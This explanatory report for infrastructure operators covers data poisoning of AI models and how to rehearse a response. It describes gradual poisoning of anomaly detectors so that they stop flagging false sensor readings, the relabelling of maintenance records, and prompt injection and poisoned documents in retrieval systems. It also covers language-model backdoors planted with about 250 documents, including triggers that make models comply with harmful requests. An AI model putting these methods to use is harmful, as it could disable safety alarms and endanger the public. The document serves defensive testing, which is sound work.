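# Red-team exercises and data-poisoning simulations for operators of AI-driven infrastructure

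## AI in infrastructure and why its data needs testing

Operators of power grids, waterworks, pipelines and railways use machine-learning models to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and advise staff. These models learn rules from examples, usually records of a plant's past behavior. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a model learns from or retrieves, so that it later behaves wrongly. An attacker can use it to make a fault detector miss a fault without breaking into the control system. Operators can rehearse their response to such an attack, as they already do for storms and network break-ins, and time how long they take to notice the corruption, stop it from doing harm and restore a trustworthy model.

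The spread of AI through infrastructure is hard to measure, but it has been described. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, finds that AI adoption is outpacing security monitoring inside plants, though Lee heads Dragos, a company that sells that kind of security.

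Regulators may provide firmer numbers. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to make utilities report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities have to explain what they use AI for and whether the model behind it is classical machine learning or generative AI, and the first filings were due within 60 days. The inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). Any test of the data also has to start with such an inventory, because nobody can check the training data of an unlisted model.

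### Where the models sit

Engineers often picture a plant as a stack of levels, known as the Purdue Model. Sensors and motors sit at level 0, controllers and supervisory systems above them, and the company's business network at levels 4 and 5. The lower levels make up most of operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses this model to show where AI applications fit. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, wrote the guidance with seven partner bodies and published it in December 2025. According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models in the business network. Its table does not separate established uses from potential ones, so it shows where AI can be used but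 not how common it is.

Near the bottom of the stack, some modern controllers check readings on the spot with anomaly detectors, small models that have learned normal behaviour and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. The model is usually trained earlier and elsewhere, possibly at a supplier, so the training data worth protecting may never have been on the controller.

The historian, further up at level 3, is the database in which a plant stores its past sensor readings and events. Predictive maintenance models use this data to estimate when a machine will need repair. The agencies describe a fictional case in which a model must warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, using sensor readings and maintenance records. The risk they name is that a faulty model could lead the company to replace equipment too early. The opposite error matters more for someone planning a poisoning exercise,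 where a model that has learned to classify signs of wear as normal gives no warning and the generator runs until it breaks.

Utilities have long used statistical models to forecast demand and are now moving this work to AI, although the agencies' table does not list demand forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, covers a partnership between Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, and Google on AI-driven forecasting. Grid operators decide which power stations to run based partly on demand forecasts, so a corrupted forecast can cost money or leave too little generation in reserve even when all equipment is working.

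The newer AI systems in the business network are large language models, which generate text in answer to questions, and agents, which use models to take actions on their own. Companies may use them to streamline workflows or to analyse plant data alongside office data. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* describes a recent use, in which several agents together support an operator's decisions. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A model kept out of safety decisions can still cause harm indirectly, for example when a maintenance planner acts on an assistant's summary of a manual that someone has altered.

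### What data poisoning is, and what it resembles

A hypothetical water utility uses an anomaly detector to monitor a pumping station and retrains it every month on the latest readings in the historian. In a data-poisoning attack, someone secretly adds records over several weeks that present slightly low outlet pressure as normal. After the next retraining, the detector accepts low pressure and raises no alarm when a water main begins to leak. The utility could also see a similar missed alarm or run of bad predictions for three other reasons.

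An attacker could falsify the live pressure reading while the main leaks, without touching the training data or the model. Inputs crafted to fool a finished model are known as adversarial examples. The model itself is sound and works properly again once it gets true readings, whereas a poisoned model keeps failing even when every sensor is accurate. The distinction is less clear for language models. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, is normally an attack on the input. But if the attacker plants that text in the operator's own document store, it is also data poisoning under the definition above, because the corruption stays in the store and reaches every employee whose question retrieves the document.

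Drift can occur without an attacker. For example, when the utility connects a new housing estate, evening pressure falls and a detector trained on last year's readings becomes less accurate. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance on securing training data that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA and other partners, treats drift as natural and expected. Its rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

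The rule is a reasonable first guess but a poor basis for closing an investigation. NSA lists an upstream change of units, such as from miles to kilometres, as a cause of drift, and that change is as abrupt as any attack. Mistaking poisoning for drift is more worrying. The poisoner in the pumping station example worked in small steps over several weeks, so staff following the rule would have attributed the result to drift. An exercise that injects only sudden, large corruption won't test whether staff can recognise gradual poisoning, which is harder to identify.

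Accidents also produce bad data. A technician fits a badly calibrated sensor, a transfer job copies the same week of readings twice, or the notes that explain a column of figures go missing. CISA and ASD's ACSC count some accidents as poisoning when they write of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", but operators will find it more useful to keep the term for deliberate corruption. Bad data has to come out of the training set whatever its cause, but if the cause was an attacker, who can adapt to new checks, staff also have reason to look for an intruder and for a second set of altered records. In the first hours, staff will often be unable to tell whether the corruption was deliberate, but they can set the suspect data aside before they know.

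### Why a clean network can still hold a corrupted model

Organisations can practise for an attack in several ways. In a red-team exercise, a red team plays the attacker, a blue team defends, and a small control team runs the exercise and can stop it. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to a scenario without touching any system. In a poisoning simulation, testers corrupt a known share of the training data on an isolated copy, retrain the model and measure what changes. Few operators have published results from poisoning simulations.

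The conventional red-team exercise is the most familiar of these to security staff, but it can miss poisoning altogether. Suppose the red team steals an engineer's password, reaches the historian and adds false readings. The blue team notices the login, closes the account, searches every server for malicious software, rebuilds the doubtful ones and declares the intruder gone. Even if it does all of this well, the model will still be wrong, because the false readings are ordinary numbers in a database and a virus scanner won't flag them. The training program is genuine and ran correctly on the data it had. The model file also passes inspection, because nobody has changed it since training and its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, still matches the one on record.

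Rebuilding the model may not help. A new model trained on data from the same historian will have the same fault, and if the false records are three weeks old, last night's backup contains them too. The team needs a clean snapshot, which is a copy of the data and model saved before the first poisoned record.

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so defenders can compare the code on a server with the code the programmers released. A model learns its rules from data, and as NSA and its partners put it, "an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic". They recommend checksums and digital signatures on datasets, and a signed record of every change. Those measures would catch someone who edits old readings in the historian. They are much weaker against a reading that was already false when it arrived, from a tampered sensor or a careless supplier, because a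 checksum computed on arrival will keep matching the false value.

The conventional exercise is still useful, because an attacker has to get in somewhere to poison the data, and closing the stolen account in the example stops the flow of false records. But the exercise isn't finished until someone has shown that the model itself works correctly, for instance by testing it on cases with known answers that the attacker could not have accessed.

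The cost figures in NSA's guidance are for poisoning data from the public web. Some large training sets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. In many cases, an attacker could buy enough control to poison a dataset effectively for about $1,000, and in some for as little as $60. These figures apply to the language models in the business network, whose makers train them on web data. They are of little use for judging the risk to a historian, which an attacker can reach only through the plant's own network, sensors, suppliers or staff.

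### What the December 2025 guidance asks of operators

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise operators to test AI for plants first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple set-ups allow quick repetition, and then on more realistic systems outside production, including ones with real hardware attached. A model should go into production for further trials only after sufficient testing. Operators that buy a model can ask the vendor how it was tested. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments, but a poisoning simulation is of little use without realistic plant data. Any copy of production data used in a simulation will need nearly as much protection as the original.

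Testing should continue once the model is running. The agencies want operators to validate models in simulated environments before deployment, add data poisoning to their threat models and watch for attempts at manipulation. Their only mention of AI red teaming is in a worked example about monitoring a predictive maintenance system, where they advise doing it "regularly". They do not distinguish between types of exercise. They also tell operators to keep refining models with new OT data, which is sound advice against drift but is also how the pumping station's false records reached its detector. According to NSA's data guidance, verification and validation are necessary each time new data enters a model, a step this advice leaves out.

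The agencies are firmer on human oversight. They say that people remain responsible for safety, and that AI should have only limited active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Operators should know how often to expect false alarms and missed ones. Staff should learn to check a model's output against something independent of it, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This may be the document's most useful advice against poisoning, because an engineer who reads a separate pressure gauge does not depend on what the detector has learned. But it requires that the plant still has engineers who know how to make such checks. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course, and they urge operators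 and governments to build in resilience now, before changes become too costly. Operators might therefore rehearse running the plant without the model while they still employ the people who used to do so.

Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of model performance. These thresholds can miss damage that doesn't show in everyday performance. For example, if an attacker corrupts only how a model handles one rare fault, its routine outputs may stay normal, and the fallback won't start unless a person orders it.

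Another key mitigation in the agencies' guidance is to push data out of the OT environment to a separate AI system where appropriate (NSA, 2025). This makes it harder for an intruder in the AI system to reach the plant, but it does not stop false readings, which travel to the AI system along the same path as true ones.

The agencies ask operators to extend their existing incident response plans to cover malicious activity against an AI system and the failure of an AI system. The plans should include how to bypass or replace the model, but the agencies leave operators to write the steps.

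The guidance also leaves the measures to operators. It sets no limit on how long an operator may take to detect a corrupted model, take it out of service or restore a clean one, and no minimum frequency for tests. It calls for performance indicators and safety thresholds without giving values. The only target figures are for the fictional generator, where the company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and they describe how well the model should work under normal conditions. Every action in the document is voluntary. An operator that wants to know whether it responded to poisoning fast enough has to define when each interval starts and ends, and decide before the exercise what would count as too slow.

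## How poisoned data changes a model

A corrupted record does harm only when a model learns from it or retrieves it. In an infrastructure company, this can happen in four ways. The record may be a live sensor reading that goes into the next retraining, part of an archive that engineers use to build a new model, or a document that a language model looks up to answer a question. A supplier may also have trained a model on the record before the operator bought that model.

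### Live sensor readings and periodic retraining

Operators often retrain a detector on recent readings to keep it accurate as pumps wear out and towns grow. An attacker who can falsify those readings can influence each new version of the detector.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) studied an attacker who controls a single sensor. The pump controller and the detector receive the same false value, so comparing their inputs reveals nothing. The attacker cannot get into the protected network beyond the controller, but the researchers assume the attacker knows how the detector works and when the operator retrains it. They argue that this assumption is realistic because states often sponsor attacks on industrial plants, but it makes their results closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

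The detector in their tests is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It trains only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The rebuilt values serve as its prediction of what the readings should be. At each time step, the detector compares prediction and reading for every sensor, pump and valve it monitors, and keeps the largest difference. This is the residual, r. An alarm sounds only if every residual in a window of W steps exceeds a threshold τ:

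alarm if min(r₁, r₂, …, r_W) > τ

The window prevents an alarm at every brief spike, but it also lets a single residual at or below τ keep the alarm silent for that window.

The operator in the study retrains only on data that raised no alarm. This blocks sudden, large falsifications, but not gradual ones. In an invented example, the pumping station's model can accurately rebuild outlet pressures down to 5.0 bar, and the alarm threshold τ is 0.2 bar. The model rebuilds a false reading of 4.85 bar as 5.0 bar. The residual is only 0.15 bar, so no alarm sounds and the record joins the training set. After retraining on enough such records, the model can rebuild pressures down to 4.9 bar, so a reading of 4.75 bar now passes as well. Eight such rounds lower the limit to 4.2 bar. A reading of 4.1 bar, which would have produced a residual of 0.9 bar at the start, then produces one of 0.1 bar and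 raises no alarm.

The filter worked as designed every time, but it only compares each record with the current model. Nothing checks how far that model has moved from the one eight rounds earlier.

The attacker also has to keep the model working properly on genuine readings, because false alarms will attract attention. This is hard, since readings in a plant depend on each other. If a tank's reported level falls while the flow into it stays high and the outlet valve is shut, a model that monitors all three has learned that these readings are inconsistent.

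#### What the tests found

The earliest of these studies concluded that such detectors were hard to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset includes seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. In a typical attack, a sensor falsely reports a low water level, so the controller keeps filling a tank until it overflows. The researchers tried to hide ten of these attacks from the detector. They succeeded with four, and only after making the false readings deviate less from the true ones. Adding two related sensors to the model prevented them from hiding three of the four. The last had needed no poison because its residual was already below the detection threshold, and the researchers could not hide it after they halved the threshold.

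A year later, in 2021, Kravchik and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They selected seven SWaT attacks on water-level sensors and hid all seven, six of them with no more than three poisoned sequences when the model read only two time steps at once. But the set-up had changed. The dataset does not record the true water levels during the attacks, so the team recreated the attacks on data from normal operation. The largest falsification in these recreated attacks equalled the sensor's full normal range, whereas some in the earlier paper went far beyond it. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Poisoning can teach a detector of this kind to accept moderate falsifications, but mostly not extreme ones.

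Both papers used recorded data, which doesn't respond to an attacker's changes as a working plant would. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to two more water datasets and to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant in which controllers adjust valves as the readings change. The researchers designed four attacks, each of which falsified one flow reading for two to three hours to force a safety shutdown. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After 4 to 11 poisoned sequences, it raised none for three of the attacks. It still raised 71 for the fourth, but they came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be of use.

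The controllers made the attack much harder to prepare. Each false reading made them move valves, which changed other readings and could set off the detector or shut the plant down early. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on the hour it began. The team therefore used data from many simulator runs to train two extra models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict shutdowns. An attacker without an accurate simulator of the target plant would struggle to do the same. Kravchik and colleagues concluded that results on recorded data do not carry over to a plant that reacts, which gives operators a reason not to rely only on a test on a historian copy.

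Counts of poisoned sequences can understate how much false data an attack needs. Each sequence of readings covers at least one full cycle of the signal, so four sequences contain far more than four false readings. In one simulated attack, the attacker injected the four sequences over a 63-hour run. In many tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed a set of poisoned data several times larger than the original training set. The attacker must also wait for the model to learn from one round of poisoned data before adding the next. If an operator retrains monthly, an attack that needs four to eleven rounds would take four to eleven months. During that time, ordinary drift may undo some of the poisoning, and staff have more chances to notice it.

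#### When poisoning failed

On SWaT, with readings scaled to a range of one, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the amount of poison required and made many attempts fail. The researchers could lower it to 0.05 without causing false alarms on that dataset, but an operator with noisier sensors may not be able to set it that low.

Giving the model longer stretches of readings also made poisoning harder. One SWaT attack slowly lowers the reported water level. When the model read two time steps at once, three or fewer poisoned sequences were enough to hide this attack at the lower threshold. Both of the team's methods failed when it read ten or more. The longer stretches slightly lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.

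Running a short-stretch and a long-stretch model side by side, with either able to raise the alarm, made poisoning even harder. For one falsification on artificial signals, the researchers needed 8 and 5 sequences to poison the two models separately, and 62 to fool both together. Poison made for one type of model failed to hide the attack from a different type, a convolutional network, in all 70 configurations tested, although it shrank that network's residuals by a similar amount. This suggests that an attacker who guesses the wrong design may still do partial damage, which an operator would miss by checking only the alarms and not the residuals.

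#### Newer work on the same path

These experiments are four to six years old and tested small detectors with a handful of sensors. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) considers the same kind of attack on indoor farms, where detectors retrain on a rolling window because growing plants and changing seasons alter what is normal. An attacker could add small anomalies over several weeks until the detector accepts a harmful spike in humidity. As at the pumping station, staff could mistake the change for ordinary drift. The paper is a threat model and does not measure how often such an attack would work.

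Poisoned data can affect controllers as well as detectors. Engineers can design a controller directly from recorded data, without first writing equations for the plant. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) reports that an attacker who alters this data as it comes in can significantly destabilise the system that the resulting controller runs, while leaving the anomaly score unchanged. This harm is more direct than a missed alarm, and because the score does not change, a normal score is weak evidence that the data is clean.

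### Archived and labelled data

Engineers build many models offline from exported historian data, alarm logs and maintenance records. An attacker can corrupt such a model by changing the stored records or the notes that explain them, without falsifying a sensor's output.

A detector that trains only on normal data learns no separate pattern for attacks, so it treats everything in the training set as normal. If the set includes a recording of a real attack, the detector may learn to accept that attack. This can also happen by accident, through missing labels or carelessly merged exports, as Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). Poisoning an archive does not have to be gradual. Live retraining in the Kravchik studies rejected data that set off an alarm, but an archive has no such filter unless engineers first run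 an existing detector over it.

Other models learn from labels. A predictive maintenance model, for instance, is trained on sensor readings labeled by whether the generator later failed. If someone changes "failed" to "healthy" in the maintenance record, the sensor values stay the same, so a check for impossible readings finds nothing. The model then learns to associate the vibration of a worn bearing with a healthy generator.

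Poisoned data damages some models much more than others. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, changed labels in traffic data from internet-connected devices and measured the effect on five classifiers that update continuously. With 40% of the training labels changed, one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.911 to 0.259, another's fell from 0.914 to 0.860, and two did not change. The two unchanged scores are almost exactly what a classifier would get by giving every record the most common label, so there may have been little for the poison to damage. If a poisoning test doesn't lower a model's score, the operator should check that the model could tell faults from normal operation before the poisoning.

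A rate of 40%, which the paper calls mild, is also far more than an attacker could plausibly change in a well-kept maintenance archive. Nwokoye and colleagues cite earlier evidence that 2 to 5% can be enough to degrade a classifier significantly. For rare faults, an attacker may need even less. If an archive of 10,000 records contains 20 generator failures, changing those 20 labels alters only 0.2% of the data but removes every example of the fault the model is supposed to detect.

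### Documents that a language model retrieves

Language models in a company's business network often answer questions using the company's own documents. In this arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the stored passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model with the question. If someone has altered a pump manual, the next engineer who asks about that pump may get a wrong answer, even though the model itself has not changed.

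*TRIS* (2026) describes systems that answer from retrieved documents as treating the retrieved text as reliable by default, and notes that an attacker needs access only to the document collection. A poisoned document must be retrieved for the right question and then influence the answer. The paper reports that in PoisonedRAG, an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, five poisoned documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90% on questions chosen in advance. At five documents per question, an attacker would need to plant about 100 documents to corrupt the answers to 20 maintenance questions, and someone looking after a small collection might notice them.

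How easily an attacker could plant poisoned documents depends on the collection a model retrieves from. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that many companies use a fixed collection, where they know the sources in advance and few people can add documents. An agent that searches the public web lacks this protection, because anyone can post to a forum. Collections in between are probably the most worrying. For example, a folder of supplier bulletins that updates automatically looks like an internal source to staff, but outsiders write its contents.

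Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested poisoned retrieval in a security tool. Their system turns a record of network traffic into a short description, retrieves similar past records with their labels, and asks a language model whether the new traffic is an attack. They poisoned the collection of past records with records of real attacks relabelled as harmless. Because the descriptions were genuine, the system retrieved them when similar attacks occurred. The researchers had in mind collections that take in outside threat reports or are shared by several security teams, where an attacker might influence part of the content.

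The paper's main defence checks whether a record's label fits its content. If a record is labelled harmless but its description resembles known attacks, the system moves it down the ranking instead of deleting it. With 1% of the collection poisoned, the defended system recovered fully, measured against the clean, undefended one. With 30% poisoned, the recovery score was 0.57 out of 1. In a collection of 2,000 records, these rates mean 20 and 600 poisoned records. The paper treats the higher rate as a stress test that review of new entries would normally prevent.

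However, full recovery only restored the system's weak original performance. On a balanced set of 499 queries, the clean system had an average F1 score of 0.270, while XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, reached 0.678. The study is good evidence that comparing labels with content helps against relabelled records. It is weaker evidence that this would help a maintenance assistant, because its manuals don't carry a label that software can check.

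The same paper tested prompt injection through retrieved documents. The hidden instructions changed the system's answer in 35 to 55% of cases when it retrieved a single document, but in only 0.6 to 2.4% when it retrieved several. A test should therefore use the same number of retrieved documents as the live assistant. Otherwise, it could greatly overstate or understate the risk.

Removing a poisoned document stops it from affecting new answers if the operator also removes it from the search index, but this does not correct the work orders that staff have already written. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that false records in an agent's memory can also affect its later plans and actions. An agent that stored a summary of the altered manual in March may still be using that summary in June.

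### Models and datasets from suppliers

A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which an operator that buys a finished model usually hasn't seen. The main risk is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger.

The largest experiment on how much poisoned data an attack needs used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, and these documents taught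 the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the smallest standard model, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text, and for the largest 0.00016%. These results suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Researchers had previously tended to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

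Gibberish is easy to measure, but it is among the least dangerous things a poisoned assistant could produce, because any engineer would notice it. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give believable but false advice about one type of valve, or to take a harmful action as an agent. Souly and colleagues name such complex behaviours as an open question. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers use to make a raw model helpful and safe, which almost every model an operator can buy has had. Nor did they get their documents past a real developer's data filters.

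Smaller experiments in the same paper partly address this. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In another, the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The trigger then made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This result is probably more relevant to operators, because a supplier might fine-tune a general model on plant manuals and incident reports, and a contractor who writes some of those documents could poison the data without access to the public web.

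Operators should not assume that the constant number also applies to anomaly detectors. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the amount of poison they needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, so more clean data protected their small autoencoder, although it did not protect the language models. An operator planning a simulation should record the poison both as a count and as a share of the clean data, and should not assume that results for one kind of model hold for the other.

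There is less evidence about suppliers of models for physical plants, and the nearest case is again a threat model. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* considers farms that train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of their private data. An attacker who has compromised one farm could send an update containing a backdoor, which would then reach the others. The trigger would be a combination of sensor values that is unlikely to occur naturally but that the attacker could produce later. Power companies that buy a fault detector trained across all of a supplier's customers similarly depend on the security of companies they have never dealt with.

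### What each path means for a test

The paths differ in what an attacker must control, in how soon the harm appears and in what investigators can find afterwards.

| Path | What the attacker must control | When harm can appear | What traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live readings | A sensor or its connection, for as long as the poisoning lasts | After one or more retrainings, when the hidden fault or attack occurs | False readings in the historian, conflicts with related sensors, gradual changes between model versions |
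| Archived and labelled data | Write access to the historian, an export or the labels, perhaps only once | When a model built from the data goes into service | Differences from older backups, labels that contradict work orders, access logs |
| Retrieved documents | The ability to add or edit documents, directly or through an outside feed | At the next question that retrieves the document | The document and its edit history, plus a list of sources for each answer if the system logs one |
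| Supplied model or dataset | Part of the supplier's training data, or an update before delivery | From delivery onwards, possibly only after a trigger | The delivered file and its version number, with most other evidence at the supplier |

A test of live retraining has to cover several retraining cycles, because a test that ends after one may show only that the first small step did no harm. Testers can replay months of recorded data on a copy of the model in a few days, but staff then lose the months in which they might have noticed something odd, so the replay tests the model better than it tests the staff. The operator also needs to keep old versions of the model, because each new version may look almost identical to the last, and the change becomes clear only when someone compares the newest version with one from before the poisoning began.

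The rehearsal can be shorter for an archive, since altering a single export may be enough. Finding out which models used that export is harder. An engineer may have copied last year's export to a laptop and built a second detector from it, and cleaning the historian will not repair that detector.

Retrieval gives the fastest feedback. Testers can plant a marked document in a copy of the collection, ask a question and see within seconds whether the answer changes. If the assistant does not log which documents it retrieves, staff who later try to trace a wrong answer to its source may have to search the whole collection, and they will find little if an attacker has since restored the original manual.

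An operator has the fewest options when it buys a model. Its staff can test how the model behaves, but they can't search every possible input for an unknown trigger, and someone else holds the training records. The practical exercise is to assume that the supplier has just reported the model as corrupted, then test whether staff can find every place where it runs, operate without it and get answers from the supplier about the training data. Staff may also find out, before a real incident, that the operator's contract gives it no right to those answers.

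## Choosing the scenario, the form of exercise and the safety limits

An operator with several models may face poisoning through live readings, archives, retrieved documents and suppliers at the same time, and no single exercise can cover them all. Planners have to pick one scenario, choose a form of exercise that can test it, and set safety limits so that the exercise doesn't cause an accident.

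### From a worry to a scenario

Data poisoning is a reasonable worry, but operators can't test it until they specify the harm it could cause. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, cite earlier research from their own institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which found that red teams testing generative AI focus too narrowly on the model and do not connect their attacks to real-world harm. They favour STPA-Sec, the security version of a technique for analysing accidents. Analysts first list the losses they must prevent, then the hazards that lead to those losses, then the unsafe control actions that create the hazards, and only then look for attacks.

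In an invented example, a water utility has a storage tank above a housing estate. The loss is flooded homes, and the hazard is a tank filled beyond its safe level. The unsafe control action is leaving the pump running when the tank is full. An attacker could cause this by faking a low reading from the level sensor, the example that Kravchik and colleagues use to explain their attack. The utility has an anomaly detector that should catch the false reading, and it retrains the detector every night on the last 60 days of data. The exercise can therefore test whether an attacker could use the nightly retraining to gradually teach the detector to accept a low reading from a full tank.

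Planners should define the harmful outcome in numbers. Suppose the tank has room for another 100 cubic metres when the false reading starts, and gains 200 cubic metres an hour. It overflows after 30 minutes. Staff need about 10 minutes to stop the pump, so the detector has to raise its alarm within 20. If the tank also has a mechanical float switch that cuts the pump, the planners should write that down, because a missed alarm alone would then not cause an overflow.

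The planners next define the attacker's access. Because the level sensor sits in an unstaffed cabinet beside the tank, they assume that the attacker can falsify its readings but cannot reach the historian. Kravchik and colleagues list several ways to falsify readings, such as replacing the sensor, reprogramming it or sending false data along its cable. They also warn that a spare sensor protects against faults but not against a targeted attack, since related sensors usually share a location and a supplier. The utility should therefore decide whether its attacker controls one level sensor or both. An attacker with write access to the historian belongs in a separate scenario, because they could change weeks of stored readings at once.

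The researchers assumed a fully informed attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule can still wait longer than the longest plausible gap between retrainings after each round of false readings. A day or so is enough against this utility, so keeping the schedule secret would do little to protect it. The simplest plan is to test a fully informed attacker first and, if the attack works, repeat it with one who has to guess the alarm threshold.

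The poisoning budget is the number of corrupted records that the test allows, as a share of the clean training data. At one reading a minute, 60 days produce 86,400 records, so a budget of 1% allows 864 records, or about 14 hours of readings. Each poisoned sequence covers at least one full cycle of the signal. A town's storage tank usually fills and empties once a day, so a single sequence would take 1,440 records, more than the whole budget. The attacks on the simulated chemical plant needed 4 to 11 sequences, which here would be about 7 to 18% of the data. A test at 1% would probably find nothing because the budget is too small, and would wrongly reassure the utility. The utility would learn more from budgets of 5, 10 and 20%, or 3, 6 and 12 days of false readings, although a chemical plant is only a rough guide to a water tank.

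Finally, the result should inform a decision that someone is willing to make, in this case whether to keep retraining automatically. Before the test, the operations manager agrees that if a budget of 10% or less delays the alarm past 20 minutes, no new model will go into service until an engineer has compared it with one from two months earlier. If only the 20% budget causes that delay, nightly retraining will continue with a weekly comparison, because the attacker would need more than 6 days of false readings. Without this agreement, a manager who likes the current arrangement could easily dismiss a bad result as unrealistic.

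#### What the defenders may still miss

Defenders who start from losses can still overlook hazards. Walsh and colleagues ran a wargame in which a blue team defended a fictional drone swarm guarding a military base, and a red team planned attacks with incomplete knowledge of the system. Both teams used STPA-Sec and listed the same four losses, but the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put sensitive information first. The blue team also overlooked one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

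The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 at least partly succeeded. One attack disguised intruders as friendly troops, but it failed because the blue team had given its own forces identification tags. Another used ambiguous signals to lure a drone away, and it succeeded because there was no countermeasure. A third used printed patterns to hide people from the drone's vision model. The blue team had considered ways to weaken the patterns, but the exercise could not show whether these would work, so the researchers concluded that they needed practical testing.

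This was one game about drones, and no group used a different method, so it doesn't show that STPA-Sec is better than the alternatives. Only one of the listed attacks involved poisoning, by filling a language model's memory with false alerts. The game still supports asking people who did not design the defences to plan the attacks. It also shows planners how to sort their scenarios by whether discussion can settle the question. Experts could agree in discussion on who should stop the pump, but they could not determine that way whether a retrained detector would accept the false level.

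### Five forms of exercise

The costs below are rough rankings, since they depend on what an operator already owns.

| Form | What it can measure | What it cannot measure | Cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether staff know who decides, whom to call and how to work without the model | Whether the poison works or anyone would notice it | Lowest: some preparation and half a day of staff time | Leaked notes about weaknesses |
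| Offline simulation | How different budgets change missed and false alarms, over many repeats | How staff and plant would react | Low to moderate: an engineer and a computer for some weeks | A poisoned file or model getting into normal use |
| Parallel copy fed with live data | How clean and poisoned models differ on current readings, and whether staff spot the difference | How the plant would react, because the copy controls nothing | Moderate: a second system for weeks or months | A link back to the plant, or confusion between real and test alarms |
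| Physical testbed | How real controllers and equipment react to false readings | How the whole plant and its staff would behave | High: specialist equipment and people to maintain it | Injury or damage at the test site |
| No-notice red-team exercise | Whether staff detect and handle an intrusion during normal work | What real poison would do, because it must stay out of live systems | Highest: possibly more than a year | Disturbed equipment, or emergency action by staff who think the attack is real |

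#### Tabletop exercises

In 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and other governments, held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and what information they and governments could share. The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were bringing AI into their plants. CISA's summary gives no findings or response times that other operators could compare with their own.

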